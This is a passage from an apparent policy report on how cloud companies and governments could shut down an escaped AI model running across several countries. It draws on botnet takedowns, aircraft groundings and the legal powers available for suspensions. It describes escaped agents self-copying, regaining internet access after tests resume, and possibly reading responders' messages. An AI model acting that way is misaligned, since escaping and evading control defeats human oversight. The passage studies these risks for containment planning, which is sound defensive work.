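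Sharing customers' data is legally riskier. US law lets a provider voluntarily give the authorities the content of a customer's files in an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously injured. A model that has so far only copied itself might not meet that test. European law restricts sending personal data, which can include IP addresses, to countries without comparable protection. AWS also promises in its agreement not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless it must do so to comply with the law or a binding order. The company in B could therefore suspend the account within minutes but need much longer to give investigators in A or C the contents of the account's disks.

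### Competitors acting together

Cloud companies would want to compare suspicious accounts and suspend them simultaneously, but competitors who agree not to serve a customer risk an antitrust claim. A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 has made companies' lawyers more aware of this risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services accuse those four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged agreement consisted largely of an essay by Dario Amodei and public replies from the other companies' leaders.

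The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Suspending one dangerous account is also a much narrower action than slowing a whole industry. A cloud company would face fairly low legal risk if it received a warning from a competitor, checked its own records and made its own decision under its own contract. The company would face more risk if it joined several others in deciding to refuse a whole class of customers or models.

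Official antitrust advice would come too late in an emergency. An article in Just Security notes that the US antitrust agencies often take months to answer a company's question about a planned collaboration. They withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors at the end of the previous administration. On 23 February 2026, they opened a public inquiry into replacing it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

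### When two governments disagree

Country A's government might tell a cloud company to delete the stolen copy in country B, while a court in B orders it to preserve the same disks as evidence. Taking the disks offline would satisfy the court and remove most of the immediate danger. But if A told the company to suspend a data centre that a hospital in B relied on, and B ordered the company to keep it running, the company would have to disobey one of them. AWS's contract allows it to act on government requests but does not specify which government's request takes priority. Microsoft's terms allow it to change or end a service in a country whose requirements may conflict with those terms. Ending the service would resolve the conflict, but it would cut off every customer there.

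A dispute in India showed how quickly such a conflict can arise. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara asked a court in Delhi to intervene, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

### Existing arrangements and their record

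The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the forum. It is the most obvious existing channel for a warning, but Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not belong to it. Just Security also criticises the lack of a coordinated response to distillation by rivals, which it blames on antitrust fears. Companies that hesitate to act together against something that costs them money may also hesitate in an emergency.

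No AI developer and cloud company appear to have published an agreement on what each would do if a model escaped, and two initiatives in 2026 did little to fill that gap. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter about cyber threats from AI (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action*, 2026). They asked governments to fund cyber defence and give more defenders access to advanced models, DW reports. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no emergency procedure, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed the accord.

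Microsoft has the longest record of using civil courts to stop attacks that run through other companies' systems. It sues unknown attackers and, without warning them, asks a judge for an emergency order, often to take over their domain names. In December 2024, it sued a group that had used stolen credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and Microsoft later named suspects in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

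Seizing domains by court order can also cut off legitimate users. In 2014, a court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were abusing. Microsoft made a technical mistake that cut off legitimate users too. No-IP said that millions were affected, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. A civil order would also be weaker against an escaped model, because a model acting alone has no owner for Microsoft to sue and may not need domain names.

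### How much power companies should have

The case for letting companies act first is that they are faster and better informed than governments. A cloud company can pause a server in minutes, while a ministry would have to ask the company which server to pause.

The objection is that nobody outside the company checks its judgement. The standard contracts let it decide what counts as a security risk, and a customer who disagrees may have to sue. The company may also have money at stake. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it would have more reason to hesitate before suspending Anthropic than before acting on a complaint about a competitor's model. Because ownership of AI computing power is so concentrated, decisions by a few US companies could disrupt hospitals and banks across whole countries. Digital Watch noted that the June order against Anthropic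 had already increased foreign governments' doubts about depending on US companies, and those governments would be no safer if a company made the same decision on its own.

These objections are much weaker when a company suspends a few accounts for a few hours than when it cuts off a data centre or a country. It would make sense to let companies suspend individual accounts on their own authority, and to require a public decision for anything larger or longer.

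### Legal protection for acting in good faith

Lawfare has published a proposal for legal safe harbours for AI companies that cooperate on safety, perhaps modelled on the US antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The CEI, a free-market advocacy group, has asked the antitrust agencies for something similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how US antitrust policy could accommodate such cooperation. These changes would help companies exchange warnings, but they would not settle who pays for a mistaken suspension.

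Suppose B gave legal immunity to any provider that suspended an account in good faith. If the agents had opened the account themselves, the law would change little, because the account would have no legitimate customer who could sue. If they had hijacked a clinic's account, the clinic would lose both its service and any compensation it had negotiated. Complete immunity would also give the provider less reason to check the warning first.

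A narrower law could limit protection to companies that had specific evidence, suspended no more than necessary, saved the disks and told a public authority within a few hours. The protection could lapse after two days unless the authority confirmed the suspension. The government could compensate innocent customers, since the public would benefit from the company's caution.

Even a well-designed law in B would not bind courts in C or make an unwilling company act. It would also not help a small hosting company that has nobody on duty at night to read the warning. B could address that last problem more directly by requiring every company that rents out AI chips to keep an emergency contact who answers at any hour and can suspend an account.

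## Multinational takedowns of botnets and malware

Police forces and companies have been shutting down malicious software in many countries at once since at least 2009, and their record is the closest precedent for stopping an escaped AI model. Much of this software runs on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to steal passwords, send spam or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Most botnets depend on a few command servers, from which the infected computers collect their instructions.

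### How a takedown works

Investigators begin a takedown by mapping the servers behind the malware. They run it on a test machine to see which addresses it contacts, then obtain records or disk copies from the companies that host those addresses. These often lead to more servers. Prosecutors need legal authority in every country where they want to seize a server or a domain name.

Police then try to seize all the servers and domain names at the same time. If one country moves a day early, the operators can use their remaining servers to send every infected computer a new list of addresses. Police or researchers usually redirect the seized domain names to their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. The infected computers then contact those servers instead of the criminals' servers, which reveals the computers' IP addresses.

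The malware stays on the computers until somebody removes it. Internet providers can warn the owners, or police can sometimes send a removal command through the servers they have taken over.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a few weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. For most of 20 November, sensors at the research institute SRI recorded about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break in. By nine the next morning they were recording 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

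Every day, computers infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for updates. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to send an update, so defenders had to block all 250. They could do this because analysts had worked out the formula and could calculate the lists in advance. In early February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers, several domain registries (the organisations that manage endings such as .com) and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group. The group needed Chinese help to block names ending in .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. When the group went public on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days. Four days later, the author released a version that could also receive updates by another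 route.

A further version, due to become active on 1 April, raised the number of candidate names to 50,000 a day. The group had less than three weeks to organise registries in more than 100 countries. Most agreed to help, but some would not block names without a court order. Piscitello, who worked at ICANN, points out in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) that even one day's delay can hamper a response when the list changes daily. Piscitello also found that some contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act.

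The blocking mostly worked, but nearly a million computers upgraded to a newer version of the worm, some of them because the group missed one domain name on 10 March and another on 17 March. Because Conficker accepted only updates signed with a secret key, the group could not use its sinkholes to send a removal command. In October 2009, about seven million computers still carried the worm.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million computers were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after defenders had neutralised its botnet. They compared 62 countries and found that national centres for helping owners clean their computers had made no visible difference. The worm's creators had long since abandoned it. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with a $72 million fake antivirus scheme that had used the botnet.

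### GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and Emotet

The GameOver Zeus botnet, which appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords from between 500,000 and 1 million computers. It caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the US Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. It was harder to seize than most botnets because the infected computers passed instructions to one another. On 30 May 2014, police and security companies began redirecting the computers to substitute servers under US court orders, with help from more than ten other countries. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected computers, they announced the operation three days later.

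US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running the botnet, but he remained free in Russia. By 10 July, researchers had found a new version of the malware that did not depend on the old network. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as more of a tug of war than a definitive takedown.

TrickBot also stole banking passwords, and criminals used it to install ransomware. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot's servers and worked with hosting and telecommunications companies abroad. US Cyber Command reportedly attacked the botnet separately. Microsoft identified 69 core servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more within days, and Microsoft disabled all but one. In total, it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, but the botnet survived.

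Emotet was a loader, a program its operators used to install other criminals' malware for a fee. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly took control of several hundred servers. They sent the infected computers a replacement file that contacted police servers and, on 25 April, removed Emotet. Ukrainian police searched the homes of two suspects, but other members of the group stayed free.

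Emotet returned in mid-November, less than ten months after the takedown. Its operators began rebuilding it by installing it on computers that TrickBot still controlled, so the incomplete action against TrickBot helped undo the more thorough takedown of Emotet.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have carried out a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates the police work. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, helps prosecutors and courts synchronise their orders. Eurojust has done so since 2022, according to its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), so preparation began well over a year before the first seizures.

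| Date | Servers disrupted | Domain names seized or disabled | Action against suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | More than 1,025 | 20 | One arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | None |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Fortune (2024), Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. Those for 2026 come from Eurojust and Martin's *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (2026). Seven countries took part in the first action and nine in the latest.

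The number of servers taken down is a poor guide to lasting effect. The 2025 targets included successor groups that emerged after the 2024 takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. They also included TrickBot, more than four years after Microsoft's operation against it. Police disrupted DanaBot in May 2025, but it was active again by November (TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

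Police dismantled the servers of StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026. Its operators rebuilt the network, and police dismantled more than 100 servers in a second takedown in November. Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, argues that criminals who rebuild leave new leads for investigators. The StealC case partly supports him, because the second takedown came within five months of the first. But the criminals had a working network again before the second takedown, which brought no arrests.

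The results depended more on whether the operators continued than on how many computers stayed infected. Conficker's operators gave up, and the millions of computers they left infected did little further harm. The operators of GameOver Zeus, TrickBot, Emotet and StealC were free to continue, and their malware survived or came back within months. The true record is probably worse than the public one, because police publicise the operations they consider successful and rarely mention those they abandon.

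### Court orders and remote cleaning

Police normally seize only the servers in their own country. Mutual legal assistance treaties let prosecutors request seizures and evidence from other countries. In the GameOver Zeus case, a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised substitute servers and let the FBI collect the IP addresses of computers that contacted them. The FBI could pass these addresses to other countries' response teams, which helped owners remove the malware. According to the Justice Department, officers never looked at the contents of the victims' computers.

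Cleaning a computer remotely is more intrusive, because police alter somebody's property without the owner's permission. US judges could once authorise searches only in their own districts, with few exceptions. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a single judge authorise remote searches across the country when suspects have used technology to hide a computer's location, or when investigators are pursuing hackers who have damaged computers in five or more districts. The rule covers searching, seizing and copying data, and prosecutors treat removing malware as seizure.

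Prosecutors have used such powers repeatedly. In April 2021, the FBI removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of US email servers, often before the owners knew the tools were there. The US Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes the court-authorised removal in November 2026 of malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites. Police in the wider operation cleaned 681 websites, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

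The main dispute is over computers abroad. The Justice Department told the committee drafting the 2016 change that a warrant would have no legal effect outside the United States. But police might not know where a computer is until they enter it, and a removal command sent through a botnet's servers can reach infected computers in any country. In 2019, French police and the security company Avast took over a server of the Retadup botnet and removed the malware from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. When the FBI took over the Qakbot botnet in 2023, it sent an uninstaller to computers "in the United States and elsewhere".

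The legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour argued in 2017 that searches of this kind violate other states' sovereignty and invite retaliation. Orin Kerr and Sean Murphy replied that the diplomatic risk was small and that international law did not clearly forbid the practice. Foreign governments have seldom objected to the removal of criminals' malware, which supports Kerr and Murphy's view. They might object more if the software were a valuable AI model, or if police damaged a hospital's computers while removing it.

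Governments have also found ways to avoid the dispute. In the Emotet case, US prosecutors stressed that foreign officers, not the FBI, had sent the replacement file from a server abroad. In 2024, French authorities offered to remove a spying program called PlugX from infected computers in other countries, and each government decided whether to accept. The FBI obtained US warrants and had the program deleted from about 4,250 computers in the United States. This procedure respects borders, but it took months and does not cover countries that refuse.

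### Using these methods against an escaped model

The four-state scenario resembles a botnet case in that the agents use other people's machines in several jurisdictions. The servers in B and C that run the model's weights are like a botnet's command servers. If D's servers only relay traffic, taking the servers in B and C offline at the same time would stop the model. Programs that the agents left on hijacked machines might keep trying to contact the missing servers. Police could put substitute servers at the same addresses, as they did with GameOver Zeus, and discover victims in countries where nobody had suspected any.

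This approach fails if D holds a full copy of the model, because the copy can continue on its own, whereas an infected computer that has lost contact with its botnet mostly waits for instructions.

The model's hardware needs make it easier to find. Conficker could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, whereas the model in the scenario needs a server with about eight high-memory chips. The cloud company that owns the server could delete the weights without a removal command. Police would need remote cleaning mainly for hijacked machines whose owners could not be found or would not act.

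Adaptation during the operation is a much bigger problem. Defenders could predict Conficker's domain names because the formula was fixed until the author released a new version, but nobody can calculate where an agent will go next. TrickBot's operators needed days to add servers, while OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the company resuming its tests in July 2026. Agents might also read the responders' messages, so responders would need phones and computers that had never been connected to the affected networks. Members of the Conficker Working Group worried that the worm's author was following their mailing list, which had grown to at least 300 people.

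The months of secret preparation that go into a botnet takedown would have to shrink to hours for an escaped AI model. Police can watch a botnet for a long time because its operators usually want to keep a profitable network running, but an escaped model could spread while investigators were still mapping where it was running. Governments can still prepare whatever does not depend on the particular model, such as contacts with authority to act, draft court applications and judges on call. After Conficker, ICANN created a fast procedure for waiving contract rules that might obstruct a domain registry's emergency response. Cloud companies and governments could agree on a similar procedure before an escape.

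A model acting alone also has no operator to arrest. That helps in one way, because once the last copy was gone, nobody could rebuild it unless someone had kept the weights. But any surviving copy would have the same abilities as the original and could start again, as Emotet's operators did. Zeigast, in *Conficker Sinkhole*, treated anything short of blocking all of the worm's domain names as failure. That standard was too strict for Conficker, but it is about right for removing every copy of an escaped model, although containment can partly succeed.

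The lack of an operator could also complicate the warrants. The US rule on remote searches applies to criminal investigations, and a crime normally requires a person who intended it. In the first days, a judge would probably accept that a human might be responsible, because investigators could not rule it out. The case for a warrant would weaken if investigators concluded that the model had acted alone.

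The most useful lesson from botnet takedowns is to act simultaneously, but this creates a dilemma on the first day. Suppose the cloud company in B is ready to pause its server at 4 p.m., but its counterpart in C will not read the warning until 8 a.m. the next day. If B acts alone, the copy in C has 16 hours to react. At 13 minutes per transfer, it could send out more than 70 copies one after another if it found enough suitable servers. If B waits for C, both copies can spread during those 16 hours.

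B's company could instead limit the server's outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second, so that sending out a full copy of the weights would take more than nine days. The copy in B would keep running and could still send commands, and the agents might notice the slower connection. The company should be ready to pause the server at once if the agents react, while officials in B keep telephoning C until they reach someone with authority.

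## Aircraft groundings and airspace closures

Police prepare botnet takedowns in secret for months, but aviation authorities have stopped thousands of aircraft in hours or days, openly and before anyone fully understood the danger. They did so on 11 September 2001, during the volcanic ash crisis of April 2010, and after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. In all three cases, deciding when aircraft could fly again took much longer than stopping them.

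Each state controls its own airspace, so its government can close that airspace or ban a type of aircraft without asking other governments. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes each state responsible for overseeing safety within its jurisdiction, as Alemanno explains in *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (2010).

Regulators usually look for advice to the one that certified an aircraft's design, because it knows the design best and deals directly with the manufacturer. That regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect, repair or change the aircraft, and it sends notices to its counterparts abroad. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2019) used such a notice to update foreign regulators on the 737 MAX. Orders take effect quickly because pilots follow controllers' instructions every day, and an airline that disobeys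 can lose its licence to operate.

### The closure of North American airspace in 2001

Hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. on 11 September 2001. Within minutes of the second crash, controllers in New York closed their airspace and controllers in Boston stopped departures from their region. At 9:25 the FAA's national command centre in Virginia halted take-offs across the country. A manager there had asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide stop, and the centre ordered the stop while executives were still discussing it, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. At 9:42, after television news reported that a plane had hit the Pentagon, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

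Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, though AIN (2007), an aviation news service, lists official counts from 4,300 to 4,873. The last airliner over the continental United States had landed by 2:07 p.m., less than four and a half hours after Sliney's order, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* credited the 9:25 order to the head of the FAA, Jane Garvey. The commission's staff are the better source because they had recordings from that morning.

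Decisions that needed senior approval went much worse. FAA headquarters had to ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort for a hijacked plane, and the Pentagon then needed approval from the defence secretary's office. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United Airlines Flight 93. Thirteen minutes later the command centre raised the question with headquarters and heard that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never made the request. The staff on duty could order 4,500 aircraft to land on their own authority, and pilots already knew how to do it, even though this was far more disruptive than launching a few fighters.

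The hijackers did not obey Sliney's order. Flight 93 flew on for 21 minutes after it and crashed as its passengers fought back. On three of the four planes, the hijackers had turned off the transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude. Grounding the other planes left fewer to check, but confusion persisted. According to Time, the FAA at one point could not account for seven aircraft. Four were the ones that had crashed, and it took another hour and a half to find the other three. The air force had also launched fighters to intercept a plane that had already hit the World Trade Center.

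When the United States closed its airspace, Canada had to handle the incoming flights. About 500 were approaching over the Atlantic and 90 over the Pacific, with one or two entering Canadian airspace every minute. Canadian officials turned back those with enough fuel and sent the rest to Canadian airports. The sorting took five minutes, according to Cader in *Four Days in September*, the Canadian transport department's own account. 270 flights turned back and 224 landed in Canada, carrying more than 33,000 passengers. The officials worked from an emergency centre designed for an earthquake, with a US embassy representative in the room.

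The two countries also had a Cold War plan for clearing their airspace, which they had practised in 1960, 1961 and 1962 by grounding civilian flights for several hours. In 2001 they used key parts of the plan without formally invoking it. But the last known rehearsal had been 39 years earlier, so everyday training probably mattered more.

Medical, firefighting and police flights continued throughout the US airspace closure of September 2001. On 12 September, diverted flights could finish their journeys and airlines could move empty planes. Commercial flights resumed at 11 a.m. on 13 September, but only at airports that had passed an 11-point security check. Fewer than 100 airports had passed that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon. A week after the attacks, only 60% of commercial flights had returned. The FAA let crop-dusting planes fly on 14 September, grounded them two days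 later over fears of a chemical attack, and let them fly again on the 18th.

Canada's transport department wrote ten sets of security rules in two weeks, taking about six hours on each instead of the usual two years. The rules had to be compatible with those the Americans were writing at the same time, because flights between the two countries had to satisfy both.

### The volcanic ash closures of 2010

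On 14 April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing up large plumes of ash, which can damage jet engines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, advised pilots to avoid ash at any concentration because experts had never agreed on a safe level. Britain's air traffic service stopped handling flights in contaminated airspace at midday on 15 April, and other countries did the same as the cloud spread. The closures peaked on 17 and 18 April, when 17 EU countries had closed their airspace completely and two partially, along with six countries outside the EU.

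Flights in Europe fell from 28,087 on 14 April to an expected 4,000 on 18 April, according to EUROCONTROL's *Update on European air traffic situation* (2010). Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights in a week. IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) estimates that, at their worst, the closures grounded just under 30% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity.

The shared rule made it easy to close airspace and hard to reopen it. Airlines ran test flights and complained that regulators were too cautious, but Alemanno argues that no EU country could be the first to depart from ICAO's guidance. A regulator that reopened alone would have been held responsible for any crash. The EU could not reopen airspace either, because each of its 27 members decided for itself.

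Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) began international conference calls with almost 100 organisations on 16 April to look for a safe limit for ash. Engine manufacturers wanted more data before agreeing to one, so test aircraft measured the ash. On 19 April, European transport ministers agreed to divide airspace into three zones by level of contamination. The next evening the CAA set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, required inspections of engines and airframes between flights, and reopened British airspace at 22:00, according to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the limit. The closure had lasted almost five and a half days, apart from a brief opening at Manchester.

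The ban may have been much wider than necessary. Early ash measurements by a research aircraft peaked at 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre, a fifth of the new limit, according to BBC News (2010). But the ash was dangerous in some places. After five Finnish fighter jets flew on 15 April, inspectors found what appeared to be severe ash damage in some of their engines, FlightGlobal reported. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions*, a study prepared for Airbus, put the lost economic output at $5 billion.

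A measured limit on ash let regulators adjust flight restrictions. When ash exceeded the limit in early May, airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again. FlightGlobal reported that the British and Irish authorities later doubled the permitted concentration, on condition that airlines assessed the risk to their own fleets. The CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* now requires British airlines to have an approved safety case to fly through more than 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre.

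### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed less than five months earlier, killing 189. The regulators that knew least about the design acted first:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours after the crash |
|---|---|---|
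| 10 March, 05:44 | The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashes | 0 |
| 11 March, 10:00 | Deadline for Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX 8 | 28 |
| 12 March, 19:00 | European ban takes effect | 61 |
| 13 March, about 18:30 | President Trump announces the US grounding | 85 |

China's order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8 covered 96 aircraft, more than a quarter of those in service, according to AIN's *China, Ethiopian Airlines Ground Their Max 8 Fleets* (2019). The regulator had little evidence. Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft* reports that it pointed out that both planes were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, but industry insiders told Zhou and Lu that the decision came from a deep aversion to risk. Whatever the motive, anyone could judge the reasons the regulator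 gave. Singapore and Australia barred the plane the day after China's order, although US regulators had stood by it the day before, according to Park and Whitley's *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore* (2019).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) banned the Boeing 737 MAX because "it cannot be excluded" that the crashes had similar causes. The ban also covered foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU, according to EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019). The FAA wanted positive evidence of a link. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts that on 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had no basis for grounding the planes.

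FAA engineers had recommended grounding the 737 Max during the investigation, but managers chose to wait for more detailed data, according to Wallace in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. One engineer's unfinished analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's guideline. It also suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to press reports summarised in *Watchdog* (Cronin, 2023). At a constant rate, that would be about 1.4% over the three days the FAA waited. The managers had some reason to hesitate, because other data suggested that the crashes were unrelated.

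On 13 March, Canada banned the plane, citing satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two flights. By then only three US airlines were still flying it, according to AIN (2019). The FAA grounded it a few hours later, citing the same satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage. Elwell insisted that "FAA made the decision", although Trump had announced it and had spoken to Boeing and the airlines beforehand (ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*). The new evidence and the FAA's isolation were both reasons to ground the plane, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. But foreign regulators had already grounded most of the world's fleet without American agreement.

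The US order let planes in the air finish their flights but not take off again. It allowed flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, and gave those affected 60 days to challenge it in court, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Failing to ground it sooner was worse. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the plane keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's certification complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes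 that the regulatory system was therefore fundamentally flawed, and that the FAA was too close to Boeing. The authority that certifies a design has the best information about it, but grounding the plane may mean admitting its own mistake.

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 after checking the design changes itself rather than delegating the work to Boeing, according to HSToday. Airlines had to make the required corrections to each aircraft, carry out maintenance and retrain pilots before flying passengers again (FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022)). The decision ended only the American ban, and other regulators had to decide when to lift their own.

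The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland. According to the FAA, it grounded 171 aircraft within hours and later approved an inspection that each had to pass. The decision to ground them was easier because the damage was visible and had happened in the United States.

### Where AI differs from aviation

Airliners have registration numbers and appear on radar. Even if Ben Sliney's order to land on September 11, 2001 had reached nobody, lack of fuel would have forced all 4,500 aircraft to land within hours. A copy of an AI model would be harder to find and stop because it has no registration number, looks like any other customer's work on a rented server, and can run for as long as the chips have power.

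An escaped model is more like the hijacked planes with their transponders off. In the four-state scenario, the cloud companies in B could pause every AI server whose user they could not verify, much as controllers cleared the airspace to isolate the planes that did not respond. But the agents might be using a verified customer's account, in which case a company would have paused honest customers and would still have to find the agents.

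The 737 MAX is a better comparison for a dangerous model that its developer still controls. Suppose agents at two unrelated companies broke into outside systems, and both ran on the same commercial model. Regulators could suspend the model on EASA's reasoning that a shared cause could not be ruled out. The developer could switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But regulators abroad would first have to hear about the break-ins and see the evidence.

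Isolating an AI system would also differ from isolating an aircraft. In 2019, a US airline could not fly a MAX to Europe once EASA had banned it. If A's government played down the escape, B and C could likewise suspend the accounts on their own territory and embarrass A into acting. But a model in D can send commands to machines in B without anyone's permission, and blocking all traffic from D would also cut off D's legitimate users.

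### What AI groundings would need

No authority has the standing for AI models that the FAA had for the 737 MAX. States would have to agree who examines a model before release and which tests it must pass. The examining authority could receive incident reports from the developer and warn named officials abroad. Because it might hesitate to admit a mistake, other states would need evidence independent of its judgement and the power to suspend the model on their own territory. Canada could ground the 737 MAX before the United States did in 2019 partly because it also had the satellite data.

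Authorities would also need to know where the model was running. Cloud companies could require customers to declare which model they ran on large groups of chips, and check the declarations when something looked wrong. Someone running a stolen model would lie, but a false or missing declaration could give authorities a reason to investigate, just as a lost transponder signal did for air traffic controllers. Authorities would still not know about copies on privately owned servers unless the owners had to register them too.

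In each country, an official on duty should be able to order a suspension for a few hours without waiting for ministers, who could then extend or cancel it. Cloud companies could practise suspensions with drills modelled on the Cold War exercises. Airlines had more than two months' notice of the 1961 grounding, which cancelled 2,900 flights. Cloud companies could likewise announce a drill in advance, move the software that hospitals and emergency services use to other machines, and then pause selected servers for an hour.

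Governments should agree in advance on the conditions for restarting. In 2010, regulators had to negotiate a safe limit for ash while millions of passengers waited. A commercial model could reasonably restart once its developer had corrected the fault and outside testers could no longer reproduce it. A data centre could reopen in stages, as airports did in 2001, with technicians clearing each group of machines before it reconnected. A stolen copy running in B would be unsafe even after a correction, so the conditions there would apply only to the services that B had suspended while removing it.

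Each state would decide when to lift its own suspension, as states did with the 737 MAX. If state B reconnected a data centre based on evidence that state C had not seen, C would have to trust B's inspectors or keep blocking B's traffic.

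## National powers to order a shutdown

No major government has a law written for shutting down an escaped AI model, comparable to the laws that let aviation regulators ground aircraft. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China would have to rely on laws about wars, disasters, unsafe products or cyberattacks. Several of these laws apply to the model's developer but not to machines running a stolen copy.

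### Existing powers in the United States

The June order against Anthropic used export law, and it worked because a company under US jurisdiction controlled the models. The president would need other powers to stop a copy of a model on somebody else's servers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, which would be hard to show if an American model escaped from an American company. The act would fit better if the United States were state B in the four-state scenario, because the threat would come from A and the stolen weights would belong to a foreign company. However, the act does not allow restrictions on the exchange of information. In 2020, federal judges blocked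 orders against the video app TikTok partly for that reason, and a company could argue that weights are information.

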